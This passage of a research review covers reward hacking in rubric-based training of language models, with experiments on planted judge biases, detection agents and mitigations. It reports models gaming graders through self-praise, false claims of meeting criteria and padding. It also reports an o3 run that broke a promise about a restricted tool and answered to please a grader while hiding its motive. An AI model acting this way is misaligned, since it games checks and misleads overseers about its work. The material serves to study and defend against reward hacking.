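3. They calculate how probable the same model finds the same answers when it sees only the prompt.
4. They subtract the first figure from the second, using the average log-probability per token.

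$$\text{gap} = \ell_{\text{prompt only}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

Suppose the average log-probability is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. The gap is −0.2, so a typical token is about 18% less probable when the model can't see the rubric. A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

The gap should close while the model is learning to meet the rubrics. If the model starts learning habits that raise the judge's score but that the rubric wouldn't prompt it to adopt, the gap should stop closing or widen again. The measurements fit this account. With the weak judges, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training, then levelled off or widened again. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so in the weak-judge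 runs it gave no reason to stop earlier.

The researchers also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 between the gap and the panel's scores. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that both climb for most of a run will correlate strongly.

The signal can't detect a bad rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's.

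### CHERRL: planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of each answer or which of the judge's preferences the model has discovered. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that plants a known preference. A normal judge scores each answer against the rubric, and a second judge checks for one chosen feature that has nothing to do with quality:

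$$\text{reward} = \text{normal score} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

The bonus was 1 if the answer had the feature and 0 if it didn't. The four features were certain words, phrases that bless the reader, self-praise and a fixed output format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench, for a total of eight runs.

They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the reward had diverged from the normal score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Because any threshold for these conditions is arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result. Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs.

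| Dataset | Planted bias | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench produced no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced these features on those tasks and would have needed more time to find them. The bonus was large. The researchers count a normal score above 0.5 as success, so the feature alone raised the score as much as improving a worthless answer to a passable one would. The six-in-eight result is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary judges get hacked.

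### Why the model found some biases early

The odds ratio in the last column measures whether the feature tended to accompany good work during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{odds that a successful answer has the feature}}{\text{odds that an unsuccessful answer has the feature}}$$

A value of 1 means no association. At 0.53, if 10% of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, about 5.6% of successful ones would.

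On both datasets, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that training reinforces whole answers, so a feature that often appears in good answers becomes more common through ordinary learning, and the model soon receives the bonus regularly. Ordinary learning discourages a feature that appears mostly in poor answers. With three runs per dataset, chance alone would produce this order on both datasets one time in 36, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. It held when the researchers changed the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0.

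If the explanation is right, a developer should worry most about a judge's preferences for features that good work usually has. A good loan memo, for example, probably contains page references and a neat table. If the judge gives slightly too much credit for tables, the model could easily exploit that early in training, and the tables would look like progress to anyone reading the memos.

Once the model had found a hack, how fast it spread depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. In five of the six runs, the feature became much more common within 100 steps, but the fixed format on VerInstruct spread slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the others. A larger model would presumably have found the format easier, so this difficulty may do less to slow hacks as models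 improve.

The hacks hurt performance, but the damage didn't show up on one common test. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, the model that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 23.7, down from 31.7 before training. A model trained without the planted bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5, slightly above both the original model and the one trained without the bias. Self-praise may have raised its score with that judge too.

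### Finding the start of hacking in a training log

CHERRL identifies when hacking starts, so it can be used to test methods for detecting that point. Wang and colleagues built a detection agent that reads a log of prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but can't see the normal score or the bonus. The agent compares answers from early and late in training, proposes a shortcut that might explain the change, writes code to count how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down the training step at which it became common.

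The best version of the agent missed the reference steps by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. The slow-spreading format hack accounted for 82 of those. Its start is hard to date by any method, since different thresholds put it anywhere from step 301 to step 443. On the other five runs, the agent was off by 4 to 16 steps. The best general coding agent, Claude Code running on a Qwen model, missed by a total of 198 steps. Simpler monitors that judged each answer separately found nothing in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help. An answer with a friendly closing phrase looks harmless until someone compares it with hundreds of earlier answers.

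All six of these runs contained hacking, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a clean run. Each run also had just one planted bias, which is much easier to find than the mixture of preferences in a real judge. The agent looks for a change in behavior over time. A developer could use its answer to go back to a checkpoint from before the change, but the judge would still have the same weakness when training resumed.

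### Stronger judges and stricter regrading

The most direct remedy is a better judge. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, this cut wrong credit about sevenfold but did not fix the rubrics. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of prompts.

A developer can also keep the same judge and tell it what to ignore. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of self-praise from training small models on scientific questions. In the paper's comparison method, a small model first imitated complete answers written by a larger one and then trained on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B. When asked to derive a physical formula after 600 steps of this training, the model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the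 rubric criteria. This answer received full marks, while another model's answer, which gave actual formulas, scored 0.648.

A keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for such claims. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, this time telling it to give no credit for merely claiming to be correct or compliant. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Because the judge regraded only the flagged answers, those answers lost about 0.57 each on average. The other model's average barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889, which suggests that the instruction did little harm to answers with real content.

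*OPD Before RL* used a stricter check for its final comparisons. A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to quote the text that satisfied each criterion about content, and the researchers confirmed that the quotation appeared in the answer. This should prevent many cases in which the judge credits an answer with something it never states. It would do less to prevent loose matches, because the judge could quote a sentence that is on the right topic but doesn't make the specific claim the criterion requires.

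Neither form of regrading was used as the reward during training, so nobody knows how long either would stay reliable if it were. A model trained against a judge that demands quotations could learn to write sentences that are easy to quote, whether or not they are true. When grading an agent, the judge would also have to quote from tool output, because the agent could make a false claim in its closing message and the judge could then quote that message as evidence.

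The small model probably picked up the habit of claiming compliance before reinforcement learning began. The larger model had seen the rubric and had been told to maximize the score, so some of its answers may have contained such claims, which the small model copied and training then rewarded. In a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score, the small model instead learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content.

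The paper's preferred method replaces the imitation stage. The small model writes its own answers, and a larger model that can see the rubric shows which next words it would be likely to write at each point. After 600 steps of the same rubric training, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of this model's answers. However, the method requires a stronger model to learn from, which the developer of a frontier model may not have.

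### Hiding some of the criteria at each step

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria each time they calculate a reward, always keeping at least three. They grade all sixteen attempts at a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the scores are comparable.

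The method does not change which attempts come out ahead on average. Let $d_k$ be an attempt's lead over the group on criterion $k$, in points, and $f$ the probability that a criterion is hidden. Before the usual scaling, and treating each criterion as hidden independently, the lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k d_k \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

Suppose two memos each lead by 4 points. The first memo's lead comes entirely from one criterion, while the second leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. When half the criteria are hidden at random, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first memo and 1 for the second. Noise slows learning, so a trick that satisfies one criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism. One drawback is that a memo that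 leads only because it found the correct cash balance also gets the noisier signal.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
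|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria raised the late scores by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. In these runs, using the full rubric and stopping at the peak would have produced a better model than hiding half the criteria and continuing to train. Developers can also combine early stopping with hidden criteria.

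The training reward would not have helped with that decision. In medicine, it was between 97.6% and 98.0% in all three runs. In science, the late answers of the model trained on full rubrics consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all reached the length limit.

Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. In medicine, hiding about half the criteria did not help the 1.7B model. Hiding 60% slightly lowered the 8B model's score late in training, presumably because too little of the rubric remained. Hiding similar criteria together worked better than hiding them separately, because otherwise a near-duplicate of a hidden criterion keeps rewarding the same trick.

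The method also doesn't correct any of the training judge's wrong verdicts. In medicine, the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%. Hiding criteria also weakens penalties and gates. On any step that hides the criterion about unsupported figures, the memo loses no points for an invented figure, so a developer would probably want to never hide criteria that must always be met.

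### Updating the rubric during training

Looking for exploits in a rubric and fixing them before training can't catch a behavior that first appears, say, 300 steps into training. Some developers therefore keep adding criteria as the model changes.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing answers. At each step, the current model and an earlier version of it each answer the prompt eight times. Another language model reads the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the meaningful ones into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight criteria to the 10 to 18 in the human-written rubric.

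The argument for the method is that training goes wrong in proportion to what the rubric leaves out. If $g_U$ is the direction in which a complete rubric would push the model and $g_R$ the direction in which the actual rubric pushes it, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le C \times (\text{total weight of the missing criteria})$$

where $C$ depends on how strongly the model responds to training. Each useful new criterion lowers this limit. The proof assumes that the judge grades the listed criteria correctly, so it says nothing about the three kinds of judge error. Rezaei and colleagues also say that their method only moves towards the full set of criteria and does not recover it.

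They trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on AlpacaEval, with and without the correction for length.

| Training | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| New criteria from comparison with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| New criteria from comparison with the previous step's model | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The headline gain is from 46.4% to 55.0%, but the length-corrected win rate is more revealing. Training on fixed rubrics raised the raw win rate by 16 points and left the length-corrected rate unchanged, so the improvement on this test came from longer answers. The new criteria, some of which targeted padding and excessive lists, added a modest 2 to 4 points that length doesn't explain.

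Rezaei and colleagues didn't measure reward hacking directly. Their method writes criteria based on differences between the current model's answers and an earlier model's, so it can miss flaws that both share. If both models praise themselves, for example, the comparison gives no reason to add a criterion against self-praise. Shared flaws are more likely when the earlier model comes from the previous step, since a habit that grows slowly will look much the same in both sets of answers.

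*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to an agent, an 8B model that searches the web and scientific papers, with up to ten tool calls per question, and writes a long report with citations. A language model first writes a rubric for each question using search results. During training, this rubric writer reads all the attempts at a question, including what the agent found, and adds new criteria. Positive criteria reward new and relevant information uncovered in an attempt, and negative ones penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate.

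To limit the amount of grading, the system keeps only the added criteria that best separate the current attempts and deletes any on which every attempt scores the same. The initial rubric stays in place.

The agent's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during reinforcement learning. Updating the rubric accounted for at most about 2 points of that gain, based on a comparison with using the initial rubrics alone. This difference grew as training went on, as one would expect if fixed rubrics become outdated. Basing the initial rubrics on search results added about one point compared with writing them from the model's own knowledge.

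A weak judge did surprisingly little harm here. When Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model, replaced both the judge and the rubric writer, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6. This doesn't contradict the results of Mahmoud and colleagues, because Shao and colleagues did not have a panel check the agent's newly earned credit. They do mention that a higher training reward did not always improve benchmark results.

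Over a long run, the rule for deleting criteria could remove penalties that are still needed. Once a penalty has worked and no attempt copies text any more, every attempt scores the same on it and the system removes it. If copying then returned, as self-praise did in Meta's experiments, the rubric writer would have to detect it again. Keeping the criteria whose scores vary most may also be risky. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives such criteria extra weight, and its late score in medicine was 27.0, below the 28.2 for the full rubric with no remedy. Perhaps the criteria on which attempts differ most are often the ones the model is just learning to game.

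DR Tulu is an agent, but the rubric scored only its final reports. Small additional rewards covered formatting, searching and citations. The experiment therefore shows that rubrics can train an agent to write better reports, but not what would happen if a judge also graded the agent's steps.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

The hacks described so far could all be narrow habits. A model can learn to add a line of self-praise without representing anything about a judge, just as it can learn to add a heading. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for something more general in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

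To measure how far a model follows the grader, the researchers changed its beliefs by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed the two. The researchers then compared the copies' behavior. Observing a single model isn't enough, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work well either, since a capable model may recognize the test.

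They applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. In one coding test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish the task without it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
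| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before the researchers changed its beliefs, so documents saying that the grader rewarded completion made little difference. Documents saying that it rewarded honesty changed the model's behavior almost completely. The early model's rates fell well below their original level with both sets of documents, probably because both made honesty more prominent, so the comparison between the two stages is imperfect.

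The trend also appeared in choices with no moral stakes. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on details such as quotation marks. Their responses to conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed much less.

Sometimes the model stated its motive in its written reasoning. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. On tests designed to bring out such behavior, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to suit it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model acted to suit the grader without mentioning it.

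This study did not examine rubrics, and the o3 result comes from a single run of an older model, which the researchers examined before the safety training that a released model would receive. Reward-seeking and hacking can also occur separately. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without thinking about rewards, and that a model that does think about rewards can still behave well. The two do seem to be related, however. When they measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, the average difference in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

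If training on rubrics has a similar effect, repairing individual criteria would not be enough. Training on a repaired rubric can remove a specific trick that no longer earns reward, but a model that has learned to work out what the grader rewards can do the same with the new rubric. Training against its bad behavior may then change only its estimate of what the grader rewards. A developer could check for this by running the same measurement on early and late checkpoints of an agent trained with rubrics, before deciding how far to trust that agent on work no grader will check.
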